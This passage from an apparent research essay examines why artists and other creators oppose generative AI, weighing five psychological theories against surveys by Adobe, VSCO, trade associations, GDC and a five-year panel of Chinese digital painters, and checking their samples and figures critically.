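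On this account, opposition should fall if developers ask artists first, explain what they will do and give them a real chance to refuse. Using a generator should not soften the objection, because it does not change how the developer got the data. Learning how the developer got it could even strengthen the objection. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports a pattern consistent with this, although people who already disapprove may also read more about the subject. The grievance should last until the procedure changes, and artists who start their careers under fairer rules should feel it less than those who were working in 2022.

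### Moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or self-interest. Unlike the other four explanations, it concerns how people hold an attitude more than what the attitude is about. One artist may believe it is wrong to train AI on work without consent, and another may believe it is wrong for machines to make art at all. Both have moral convictions, but a licence from every artist in the training data would satisfy only the first.

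The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. This is separate from attitude strength, which researchers measure by how extreme, certain or important the position is. A strong attitude lasts, resists persuasion and guides behaviour. Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) found that moral conviction had effects that these other measures did not explain. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed, and groups that disagreed on a moral issue had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it.

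Moral conviction can also outweigh procedural fairness when people judge an outcome. In 2000, US federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and he later returned to Cuba with his father. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before the raid, after it and after his return. People's moral convictions about where he belonged predicted whether they later thought the outcome was fair, but their earlier views on the fairness of the authorities' procedures did not. This suggests, by analogy, that an artist who thinks machine-made art is wrong would reject a decision to allow it even after a well-run consultation.

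Researchers often test for this kind of attitude by asking whether benefits would change it. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed genetically modified food. Of the opponents, 71% agreed it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar test to AI. Between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said that good consequences would not change their view, that the scale of the activity made no difference, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the paper reports that most opponents of AI-generated art disregarded its risks and benefits.

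People can be wrong about what would change their minds, so these participants' later behaviour is better evidence. The researchers invited them back 75 or 573 days after the survey for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on the earlier moral measure used AI 42% less. If people with average scores used it ten times, those one standard deviation above them would use it about six times. The earlier scores therefore still predicted behaviour more than a year later, but the participants' attitudes may have changed in between, and artists may not behave like them.

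Much other opposition to AI does weaken when people expect benefits. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 Americans about AI in 940 occupations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the share of occupations in which people supported automation rose from 30% to 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. Support for automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94% to 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool to support human work. So even people who object on principle may object only to AI replacing human workers.

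If artists' opposition rests on moral conviction, it should be strongest among those who see the issue in moral terms, whatever they earn. Better tools and higher incomes should make little difference, and offers of money might increase opposition. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found in 2007 that adding money to a proposed peace deal made Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees angrier if they saw the issue as sacred. Moral arguments, or an end to the practice artists object to, should do more to reduce opposition.

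### The predictions side by side

The table adds the acceptance models. Their row assumes that attitudes improve along with willingness to use.

| Theory | Who should oppose most | What should reduce opposition | Should use soften it? | How it should change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance models | Artists who find generators useless or difficult | Better and easier tools | Yes, if the tool helps | Fades as tools improve |
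| Economic threat | Artists whose clients can easily switch and who have few other ways to earn | Secure commissions, new paid work or compensation for losses | Only if it protects or raises income | Follows expected income, and may grow as tools improve |
| Identity threat | People for whom being an artist is central, including amateurs | Labels on AI pictures and recognition of human skill | Unclear: familiarity may help, but seeing the tool match one's skill may hurt | Grows as AI pictures approach human work, unless artists come to define their skill differently |
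| Psychological ownership | Artists whose own work or style a company used | Control over that use, or removal of the work | Only towards tools the artist controls | Lasts while companies use the work |
| Procedural justice | Artists whom nobody asked, above all those who also lost work | Asking first, explaining and respecting a refusal | No | Lasts until the procedure changes, and is weaker among artists who start later |
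| Moral conviction | Artists who see the issue as one of right and wrong, whatever their income | Moral argument or an end to the practice, but not benefits | No | Stable, with little response to better tools |

These predictions are about averages, and some need a further assumption. For example, the theory of economic threat predicts growing opposition only if better generators take more work away from artists than they create for them.

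### Why asking artists whether they feel threatened is not enough

If a survey found that artists who feel threatened by AI oppose it more, all five theories could explain the result. An artist might say she feels threatened because a client has left, her skill seems worth less, a company has copied her portfolio, the company didn't ask her first, or she thinks AI is doing something wrong to art.

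Even the answers to more specific questions can fit more than one theory. An artist who says "AI could replace me" may be worried about income or identity. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats this expectation as an identity threat, because people who lose a job also lose the activities through which they express who they are. "They stole my work" could express ownership, anger at the procedure or a moral conviction. It would also count as a realistic threat on the Stephans' definition, which includes theft.

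Even an objection to training without consent can be partly economic. An illustrator who refuses to let a company train on her work may be protecting her future fees. In a 2026 paper, Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li study who owns workers' expertise when firms use it to build AI. Writing about the paper, the Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that resistance can emerge when a new system redistributes knowledge and bargaining power.

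Artists asked to explain their opposition in their own words may also give reasons that did not cause it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that people with moral objections typically justified them in practical terms. An artist who says "it will put us out of work" may oppose AI just as much after learning that her job is safe. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found appeals to principle in 30% of the reasons people gave about an AI primary school teacher and 22% of those about an AI lawyer, the two least acceptable uses it examined. People may have rejected these uses because of a principle, or disliked them first and come up with the principle afterwards.

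Asking whether something is morally unacceptable is not enough either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, used three statements of that kind about autonomous weapons. It acknowledges that these statements are poorly suited to detecting opposition that depends on results, and that detecting it would require questions that vary performance, legality or harm to civilians.

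### Observations that would separate the theories

Researchers can apply the same method to artists. They could describe several generators that make equally good pictures, changing one fact at a time, and ask artists to rate their opposition to each from 1 to 7. One fact would be whether the generator competes for the artists' clients or serves a market where artists don't work. Another would be whether its developer licensed all the training pictures or took them without asking.

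As an invented example, suppose artists' average opposition is 6 for an unlicensed generator that competes with them, 5 for a licensed one that competes, 3 for an unlicensed one that does not, and 2 for a licensed one that does not. Competition then adds three points and the lack of a licence adds one, so economic threat would explain more of the opposition than consent. If the licensed competitor were instead rated 3 and the unlicensed non-competitor 5, the lack of a licence would add three points and competition only one, so consent would explain more.

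Licensing changes both ownership and procedure, so distinguishing their effects requires other cases. If a developer consults artists, listens to their objections and uses their pictures anyway, procedural justice theory predicts somewhat less opposition than if the developer had never asked. Psychological ownership theory predicts little improvement, because the artists still lose control. If a developer asks nobody but happens to leave out a particular artist's work, her sense of ownership gives her no reason to object, but she may still resent how the developer treated other artists.

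If identity threat explains opposition, artists should oppose a generator that makes art seem easy even if it was trained only on paintings long out of copyright and does not compete for anyone's commissions. Neither lost income nor lack of consent could explain that opposition. To test for moral conviction, researchers could increase the benefits to artists while keeping everything else the same. Artists who oppose the generator on moral grounds should hardly change their ratings.

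Artists who oppose image generators may object to AI in general. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's moral judgments across several uses of AI. If artists share this attitude, those who most oppose image generators should also object to AI unrelated to art, such as a program that reads X-rays. Artists who object only to the use of their own pictures would have no reason to oppose such a program.

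Artists' ratings of imaginary generators may not match what they do when a real one appears, so researchers also need to follow the same artists over time, especially before and after a sudden improvement in image generators. Among artists who start with the same attitude, the acceptance models predict less opposition after the improvement, the economic threat theory predicts more among those whose clients can now use a generator instead, and the moral conviction theory predicts almost no change. A survey taken only after the improvement could not distinguish artists who stopped objecting because of it from those who had never objected.

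## What surveys of creators report and whom they reach

Surveys can show how widespread opposition to generative AI is among creators, and whether it is strongest where the theories predict. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In one survey, 99% of professional visual artists disliked generative AI, while in another, only 10% of creatives belonged to the most sceptical group. Most of these surveys were run only once, unlike the annual ones by the Game Developers Conference, so they can measure how strong opposition is but not how long it lasts.

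### Artists recruited through other artists

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Anyone who had earned money from visual art, from illustrators to tattoo artists, could take part. Three quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

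The researchers recruited 35 participants through flyers at a convention for professional artists and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from social media. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, asked artists in the same circle of contacts to share a screening form on sites such as Bluesky and Instagram. Applicants had to show that they were professionals, for example with a portfolio. Nobody was paid for completing the questionnaire.

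Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly. At work, 85% never used it and 88% never used image generators. So about 14% used it despite disliking it, often because an employer or client wanted them to. About a third said their superiors or clients encouraged using AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers who expected AI to save time. Freelancers' clients more often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation.

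Many artists also reported harm to their careers. Just over half (54%) said generative AI had reduced their income, while 43% reported no clear effect. Far more (90%) reported fewer opportunities to earn, and 80% believed they were competing with AI. At least 45% therefore disliked generative AI without reporting that it had reduced their income. Economic threat could still explain their dislike if they expect to lose income later.

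The artists' comments give some support to several theories. Some artists had tried early generators and given up because the pictures were unusable, as acceptance models would predict. One illustrator stopped experimenting with Midjourney after learning that its developers used artists' work without permission, which better fits the theories of ownership, procedural justice and moral conviction. A few comments cannot show how common each reason is.

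### Adobe's undecided middle

Adobe sells Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, so it has a commercial interest in how artists feel about AI. Its report *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (June 2026) covers nearly 2,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Adobe divided them into four groups by their attitudes to AI and their use of it. The largest group, the "pragmatic middle", made up 41%. Two groups more favourable to AI made up 49%, and "deliberate skeptics" made up the remaining 10%.

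Adobe describes the middle group as undecided and "still reachable", as a company might describe potential customers. But most of the group used AI at least weekly, and 86% said it had been positive for their work overall. Even so, 92% believed that AI should not train on artists' work without consent.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) gives more detail about a survey of 1,433 people in the US and UK, conducted from April 27 to 30, 2026. The survey was "brand-blind", meaning that respondents did not know which company was behind it, so they had less reason to flatter Adobe. But the category of "creators", which accounted for 827 respondents, includes hobbyists and others whose main occupation may not be creative work. Adobe's three-country research also excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI.

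The results for American professionals are more directly comparable with those of Jiang, Taylor and Agnew. Half of these professionals were excited about AI, 30% were mostly open to it, and 20% were sceptical or against it. Among illustrators and artists, 42% were excited and 25% were sceptical or against it.

The figures for illustrators probably come from only 85 people. Adobe's percentages by role fit exactly if its sample contained 123 graphic designers, 85 illustrators, 102 photographers and 93 video professionals. Those numbers add up to the 403 American professionals in the second report. With so few illustrators, the 42% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. The difference in excitement between illustrators and the other three roles combined is also small enough to be due to chance.

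### Using AI without approving of it

Much of Adobe's research was about what AI does for people's own work. For *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), the online magazine Creative Boom surveyed 882 creative professionals and also asked about AI's effect on the industry, where the answers were much gloomier. Although 86% used AI tools, only 10% thought the overall effect was positive, while 58% called it mixed and 28% negative.

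These results are compatible with Adobe's. A designer may finish mock-ups faster with AI and still think it is driving down everyone's fees. In one Adobe survey, about 86% of working creatives felt positive about AI on balance, while 46% were likely to call it a threat to their profession.

People may also hide their use of AI. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells stock images and design templates. Of these, 58% used AI every day and more than half did not tell their clients. An illustrator in the survey by Jiang, Taylor and Agnew called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" in any serious field. Most participants in that survey answered through a personalised link, so some who used AI may have been reluctant to admit it, and the true share of non-users could be lower than 85%.

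Survey results also depend on what counts as AI. PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (2026) describes a survey by VSCO, a company that sells AI photo-editing tools. VSCO questioned 401 photographers in the US and Canada, recruited independently of its own users, and found that 83% used AI. But 44% of them were enthusiasts who earned nothing from photography. Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* also notes that some of the AI was not generative. A program that sorts a wedding photographer's files does not compete with her the way an image generator might.

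VSCO also reported that only about 5% of respondents felt threatened by AI, while 32% were curious, 19% excited, 17% sceptical, 14% hopeful and 12% inspired. These shares add up to 99%, so respondents seem to have chosen one reaction from a list. A photographer who felt both sceptical and threatened would have had to pick one, so the share who felt any threat could be much higher than 5%.

Asking about specific uses of AI can reveal opposition that a general question does not. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 publishing professionals and agents between February and May 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 80% of all respondents thought AI benefited parts of society. Yet 97% of the novelists were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels, compared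 with 43% for editing text and 30% for finding facts. A third of the novelists used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.

The table shows how different the questions were.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Taylor and Agnew | 378 professional visual artists | 85% never use generative AI at work | 99% dislike generative AI |
| Adobe | Nearly 2,000 professionals and creators | 25% of the largest group use AI daily | 10% belong to the sceptical group |
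| Creative Boom | 882 creative professionals | 86% use AI tools | 10% think AI's effect on the industry is positive |
| VSCO, via PetaPixel | 401 photographers, 44% unpaid | 83% use AI | About 5% chose "threatened" as their reaction |
| University of Cambridge | 258 novelists | 33% use AI in their writing process | 97% are extremely negative about AI writing whole novels |

### Lost work and consent

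Professional associations have asked more about lost work. The Association of Photographers, a British trade body, surveyed its members in January 2026, and about 600 of 3,000 replied. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026), 58% said they had lost commissions to generative AI, the same share as a year earlier. Their average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. Most (85.3%) wanted AI training to be opt-in, and 89.9% had no interest in licensing their pictures for it.

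PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, even though their estimated losses to AI more than doubled. Both could be true if photographers found other work, but an estimate of what someone would have earned without AI is much less certain than a figure from their accounts. The Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), states that income is "down by 142%", which is impossible. That figure seems to be the 142% rise in average losses, misreported as a fall in income.

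The Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, published in the autumn, received responses from 549 illustrators. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 relayed the results from the British trade magazine The Bookseller in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). In the survey, 46% of respondents reported losing work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw AI images, and 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees. Almost all (98%) wanted companies to get permission before training AI on copyrighted illustrations.

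More than half of the illustrators in the Association of Illustrators' survey said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months. The association cautions against blaming AI for all of this, because the weak economy and shrinking creative budgets also hurt illustrators. The survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked people whom AI had not affected to respond. But it also said that the evidence would support campaigning, and it listed harms such as reduced fees before the questions began. Illustrators with a grievance probably had more reason to take part.

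Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* reports that almost three quarters of UK musicians see unregulated generative AI as a threat to their livelihood. Because the finding concerns unregulated AI, it is unclear how many would object to AI under rules they considered fair. The figure appeared in a January 2026 report by five bodies, including the Independent Society of Musicians. They used it to lobby for new laws, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. The report combines surveys covering about 10,000 creators, but combining surveys does not remove any bias they share.

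Among the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. Some had lost other work that supported their writing, such as copywriting. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) also mentions competition from AI-generated books and from imitations sold under real authors' names.

Gallup describes a study in the Journal of Cultural Economics that found little evidence that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings in the US. The study compared occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with. Because these models work mainly with text, that is a poor measure of an illustrator's exposure to image generators. Averages for whole occupations can also hide large losses among some freelancers. The study is therefore better evidence against a general collapse in artists' incomes than against the losses that individual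 artists report.

### How much selection could explain

People who dislike AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew told artists that their survey concerned AI's effects on the workplace, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted those with strong negative views. They do not claim that their respondents represent all professional artists.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be. It uses odds, which compare the people who hold a view with those who do not. If 60% of artists dislike AI and 40% do not, the odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. If 99% dislike it, the odds are 99. Then:

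Observed odds = true odds × (response rate of opponents ÷ response rate of others)

If 60% of artists dislike AI, a survey would show 99% only if those artists were 66 times as likely to respond as the rest, since (99/1) ÷ (60/40) = 66. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 artists dislike AI. If 396 of those 600 respond (66%) and 4 of the other 400 do (1%), 99% of the 400 responses are negative.

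If the true share is 90%, the odds are 9 and opponents need to be only 11 times as likely as other artists to respond; if it is 97%, they need to be only about three times as likely. An artist who is angry about AI might well be three times as willing to complete an unpaid questionnaire on the subject. A ratio of 66 would be hard to believe if every artist had received the same invitation.

But not every artist saw the invitation. When a survey spreads through personal networks, the response rate in the formula has to include the chance of seeing the invitation. Suppose that posts from the researchers' contacts reach 33% of the artists who dislike AI but only 1% of the others, because artists tend to follow people who agree with them. Suppose too that opponents who see the invitation are twice as likely to respond. The ratio of the two groups' response rates is then 33 × 2 = 66, without an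 extreme difference in willingness to respond.

The sample may have come from particular communities. About two thirds of the participants identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew suggest that art may be more accessible than other careers to people who face discrimination or cannot easily work in an office, but such a high share of LGBTQ+ participants probably also reflects whom the invitations reached. This does not show that the participants' views on AI were unusual. Checking their portfolios made it more likely that they were real artists, but did not make the sample more representative.

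Uneven response rates could more easily distort the less extreme results. If people with a strong dislike of AI were 11 times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of about 51% would appear as 92%. If artists who never use AI at work were 11 times as likely to respond as those who do, a true share of 34% would appear as 85%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that dislike is widespread among artists than that most artists dislike AI strongly or never use it at work.

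With a membership list, researchers can set firmer limits. If 58% of the 600 photographers who replied had lost work, that is 348 of the association's 3,000 members. The true share must then be between about 12%, if no other member had lost work, and about 92%, if every other member had. That range is wide, but researchers can't calculate one for a survey that spreads through social media, because they don't know how many artists saw the invitation.

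Selection alone is also unlikely to explain the difference between Adobe's results and those of Jiang, Taylor and Agnew. If 25% of illustrators were opponents, they would have to be 297 times as likely as other illustrators to take part in order to make up 99% of a sample. The surveys also asked different questions, and an illustrator who calls herself "mostly open" to AI could still dislike it. Adobe may also have missed opponents who did not want to spend time on a survey about AI. The true share of professional artists who dislike generative AI is probably between the two results, but neither survey shows where.

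### Which differences between creators hold across surveys

Illustrators seem more reluctant than most other visual creatives. In Adobe's American sample, they were the least excited about AI and the least likely to use it daily, at 34% compared with 38% to 41% in other roles. They were also the least likely to have used AI in their work in an older survey of 787 Society of Authors members, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. In that survey, 37% of translators and 25% of non-fiction writers had used it.

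Illustrators' reluctance does not seem to match how much work they have lost. In the associations' surveys, a smaller share of illustrators (46%) than photographers (58%) reported losing work. Of the four roles in Adobe's survey, illustrators were also the least likely to call AI a threat to their profession (17%, which seems to count only strong agreement). But 48% of them strongly agreed that AI should not train on artists' work without consent, compared with about 37% across the other three roles. This pattern fits the theories of ownership and procedural justice better than the theory of economic threat. The evidence is weak, because Adobe's sample included only 85 illustrators and the associations may attract different kinds of members.

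Fiction writers also appear to use AI less than people who write for businesses. A third of the novelists in Collett's survey used it. According to Self-Publishing Advice, 61% did in a 2025 survey of 1,481 writers run with the agency Gotham Ghostwriters. Only 291 of those writers were fiction authors, according to Authors AI's *The AI adoption gap for authors*. The rest included journalists, technical writers and marketing writers. The gap may exist because novelists feel that a book is more personally theirs than a product description, or because AI is more useful for writing product descriptions.

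Designers' position is less clear. Adobe found that American graphic designers were the most excited about AI of the four roles it surveyed, at 54%. But Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that designers were the most sceptical group in a University of Exeter survey of British creatives, with 81% saying AI dulled creativity, compared with 63% of writers and journalists. The two surveys may have measured different things, since a designer could be excited about using AI and still think its results look alike.

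Survey results also differ on whether professionals like AI more than amateurs do. In VSCO's survey, 49% of working photographers reported positive emotions about AI, compared with 37% of enthusiasts. In Adobe's survey, 50% of professionals were excited about it, compared with 58% of creators, the category that includes hobbyists.

Support for consent is much more consistent. Even in Adobe's brand-blind survey, 70.5% of American creative professionals agreed that AI should not train on artists' work without their consent. Among the novelists, agents and publishing professionals in Collett's survey, 86% favoured opt-in, close to the 85.3% among photographers. The shares depend on the wording and who replied, but large majorities wanted consent both in groups where most people used AI and in groups where most did not.

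## How creators' attitudes have changed since 2021

Two sets of surveys have tracked creators' attitudes to generative AI from year to year, with opposite results. A small group of Chinese digital painters became much more favourable to it between 2022 and 2024. Games industry workers, most of them in North America and Europe, were far more likely to call its effect on their industry negative in 2026 than in 2024. The two sets of surveys also measured change in different ways.

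### Following the same people or asking new ones

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, so they can see who changed their mind. In a repeated cross-section, they question a new sample each time. This shows how the average opinion in a profession changes, but the average can change even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 illustrators oppose AI. Over two years, 200 of the opponents give up illustration, and nobody changes their mind. A survey of a new sample of illustrators would now find 50% opposed (400 of 800) instead of 60%, which would make illustrators seem more accepting of AI. A panel study that kept following the 200 who left would find no change.

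Panels have other weaknesses. People who drop out may differ from those who stay, and people who enter the profession after the panel starts are missing. Repeated interviews can also affect participants. For example, a painter might try a generator because they expect to be asked about it next year.

### Seventeen painters in China

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. The researchers recruited them on social media and required at least a year of digital painting experience, some awareness of generative AI and a commitment to all five years. Eleven were professionals employed by game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Each year the painters rated 12 statements from 0 to 10 and then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

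| Average score (0 to 10) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to applying generative AI to creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarification | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

In 2021 only one of the painters had used generative AI in creative work. By 2022 the group understood it better and used it slightly more, but liked it less.

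Their attitude improved along with their opinion of the tools, as acceptance models predict. Agreement that AI could reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, and worry that it would make art look alike fell from 7.40 to 2.57. But Meng and colleagues did not separate the effect of better generators from everything else that changed in those years, such as what colleagues and clients expected.

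The early objections sounded like matters of principle. In 2022, ten painters argued that creativity is uniquely human and that recombining existing pictures is not creative. If these objections were moral convictions of the kind Skitka studies, they should have persisted as the generated pictures improved. Some may have, since a painter can use a tool and still deny that its output is art. But after about a year, the objections no longer prevented favourable ratings.

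### Reluctant adoption

The interviews suggest less of a change of heart than the scores do. In 2022, one painter's colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat, and he felt out of touch if he ignored them. Another artist did not trust the technology but tried it for fear of being left behind. By 2024, a third artist said clients might ask why someone had not used AI for concept sketches. The first painter still disliked AI art that year, but said he had "no choice" because it could finish in a minute what took him ten days.

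One woman's answers show that an artist can use AI and still have grievances about it. In 2022 she said that an AI borrowing from her drawings without permission was stealing her future opportunities. Two years later she was using AI to generate backgrounds and found it extremely convenient. In 2025 she told the researchers it was ridiculous that she used to finish one game concept drawing a week and could now make three a day for almost the same salary.

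Others also had mixed feelings by then. Five painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment in 2025, and six had tired of how polished and alike AI pictures looked. Some were limiting their use of AI. One sketched by hand, used AI to add the colour and corrected the result herself. Another always painted part of the picture, such as the character's face, without AI because she felt her identity remained in that part.

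### How much the painters' scores can show

The paper's text gives the number of participants as 14 in 2023 and 13 in both 2024 and 2025, but its appendix lists 15, 14 and 14. The averages support the appendix. If each painter gave a whole-number score, the 2025 average of 7.57 is possible with 14 painters (106 ÷ 14) but not with 13.

Dropout cannot explain the rise. Three of the original 17 were missing in 2025. If all three had stayed at 1.20, the average in the most hostile year, the average for the whole group would have been:

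(106 + 3 × 1.20) ÷ 17 = 6.4

Even if all three had given a score of zero, it would have been 6.2. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the rise from 1.20 to 7.57 is roughly ten times its standard error.

It is much less certain that other painters changed in the same way. People who agree to five years of interviews about AI are probably more curious about it than most, and these painters were young, averaging 26 at the start. Knowing that the researchers would return the following year may also have made some of them reluctant to sound stubborn.

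Each attitude was measured with a single statement, and some of the statements are poor. For one, respondents rated their agreement with having "a general view, either favorable or skeptical" about the future of AI-assisted art, so a convinced sceptic could reasonably give it a 10. The statement about overall attitude is clearer, but a painter could give it a high score because she enjoys using AI or because she has accepted that she needs it.

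The copyright statement matters most here, but it concerns the copyright and authorship of AI-generated works, so it does not measure opposition to training. A painter who wants to own the pictures she makes with AI could agree with it as strongly as a painter whose portfolio a company has copied. The interviewers also asked whether unauthorised training is unethical and whether artists should decide how their work is used, but the paper gives no yearly count of the answers. The rise from 7.82 to 9.57 therefore shows growing concern about unclear rules, which may or may not include anger about training.

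Meng and colleagues also found that professionals became more favourable than hobbyists. By 2025 the professionals' average was close to 8 and the hobbyists' around 6. Professionals also worried less about falling demand for their work, which fits poorly with the theory of economic threat, since they had more income to lose. VSCO's survey of photographers found a similar gap in use, with 68% of professionals and 34% of hobbyists using AI at least weekly, according to Digital Camera World, though not all of the AI they used was generative.

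But the comparison among the painters covers only five professionals and three hobbyists. It leaves out the six whose professional status changed, including two who were professionals in 2021 but no longer were by 2023. The "professionals" are therefore only those who were professionals in both years. The overall average, which implies a total score of 106 for all 14 painters, gives a rough check on the effect of this. If the five professionals averaged 8 and the three hobbyists averaged 6, the six left out must have averaged (106 − 40 − 18) ÷ 6 = 8. The six therefore did not include a large hostile group, though one or two of them could have been hostile.

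### Game developers grow more negative

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people across the games industry, from artists and programmers to executives. Each survey uses a new sample. The table draws on GDC's *State of the Game Industry* reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 | Over 2,300 |
| Impact the question asked about | The impact AI "will have" | The impact AI "is having" | The impact AI "is having" |
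| Negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Mixed | 57% | 51% | 30% |
| Positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| Use generative AI themselves | 31% | 36% | 36% |

Both increases in the negative share need qualifying. Between 2024 and 2025, the question changed from asking for a forecast to asking for a judgment about the present. Someone who expected a mix of good and bad effects in the long run might still have called the first results bad. But the share who were very concerned about the ethics of generative AI also rose, from 42% to 51%, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

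The sample changed between 2025 and 2026. GDC tried to reach more investors, marketers, support staff and people outside the United States, and it gave different groups different questions. The 2026 report warns that these changes make comparisons between years difficult and that reliable ones will not be possible until 2027. It still compares the 52% with the two earlier figures, as does the online summary by GDC (2026), which omits the warning.

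The 2026 results by occupation help show how much the change in the mix of respondents could matter. The negative share was 64% among visual and technical artists, 63% among game designers and writers, and 59% among programmers. These three groups made up 55% of respondents and averaged about 62%. Since the overall share was 52%, the other 45% of respondents must have averaged about 40%. That is still higher than the 30% for the whole 2025 sample, so no reweighting of these two parts of the 2026 sample would bring the total down to the 2025 level. Reaching more marketers and executives should, if anything, have lowered the negative share, because people in business roles were among the most favourable.

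Even within each occupation, the kind of person who answered may have changed between the two years. Negative answers rose from 30% to 52%, so the odds of a negative answer rose from 0.43 to 1.08. If opinion had not changed, critics would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to answer, relative to everyone else, as they were the year before. A change in recruitment could cause that, but it would be a large shift for one year. Attitudes in the industry probably did become more negative, though nobody can yet say by how much.

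In 2024, programmers in the games industry were among those more likely to expect a positive effect from AI, and visual artists were among those more likely to expect a negative one. Two years later, the gap between the two groups was surprisingly small, at five percentage points, and could be due to chance because each group had fewer than 400 people. The industry's turn against AI was therefore not limited to visual artists. Programmers outside games, who are less likely to work alongside artists, may think differently.

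In 2026, more than 1,600 respondents described what guides their decisions about using AI. About 30% of the responses opposed using it at all, and the main objections were the source of the training data, energy consumption and job replacement. The 30% is approximate because GDC used an AI tool to sort the responses.

### Other repeated measurements

The research firm Omdia also surveys a pool of developers called the Game Developer Collective. The share who used generative AI rose from 24% in late 2024 to 36% in early 2025, then fell to 29% in early 2026, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). In the latest survey, 47% thought generative AI could harm the quality of games and 11% thought it could improve quality. 80 Level's *Developers Are More Worried That Generative AI Will Lower Quality of Games* reports that worry about quality had increased since the year before. This supports the direction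 of GDC's results, though Omdia also worked on those.

Only the Association of Photographers in Britain has repeated a question about AI training. In January 2026, 89.9% of respondents did not want to license their pictures for it. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) reports that this was 5.8% more than in 2025, so the 2025 figure was about 84% or 85%. Refusal seems to have grown even though the share of photographers who had lost commissions to AI did not change, although their losses were larger.

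The increase may be smaller than it looks. Some members who replied seem to have skipped questions. PhotoWorkout gives totals and averages for the number of pictures licensed, and dividing the totals by the averages implies about 170 answers in 2025 and 130 in 2026. If similar numbers answered the question about training, a rise of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance. The finding that refusal was very high in both years is much more reliable than the increase.

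Some surveys instead ask people once how they have changed. Creative Boom's *Have your views on AI changed?* (2026) asked members of its online community in May 2026 and found them divided. The anxiety of a year earlier had been joined by "a grudging recognition". PetaPixel reports that 44% of working photographers in VSCO's survey said they had used more AI in 2025 than in 2024. Such answers depend on memory, and people may remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

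### Why the painters and the game developers differ

The two series conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. GDC publishes its reports early in the year, so the three results probably describe opinion in late 2023, late 2024 and late 2025. The painters' views changed most before or during the first part of that period. Their average fell from 8.07 in 2024 to 7.57 in 2025, which could be chance, and criticism returned in the interviews. The only clear conflict is between 2023 and 2024, when the painters became three points more favorable to AI while GDC's negative share rose. GDC also changed its question in that interval.

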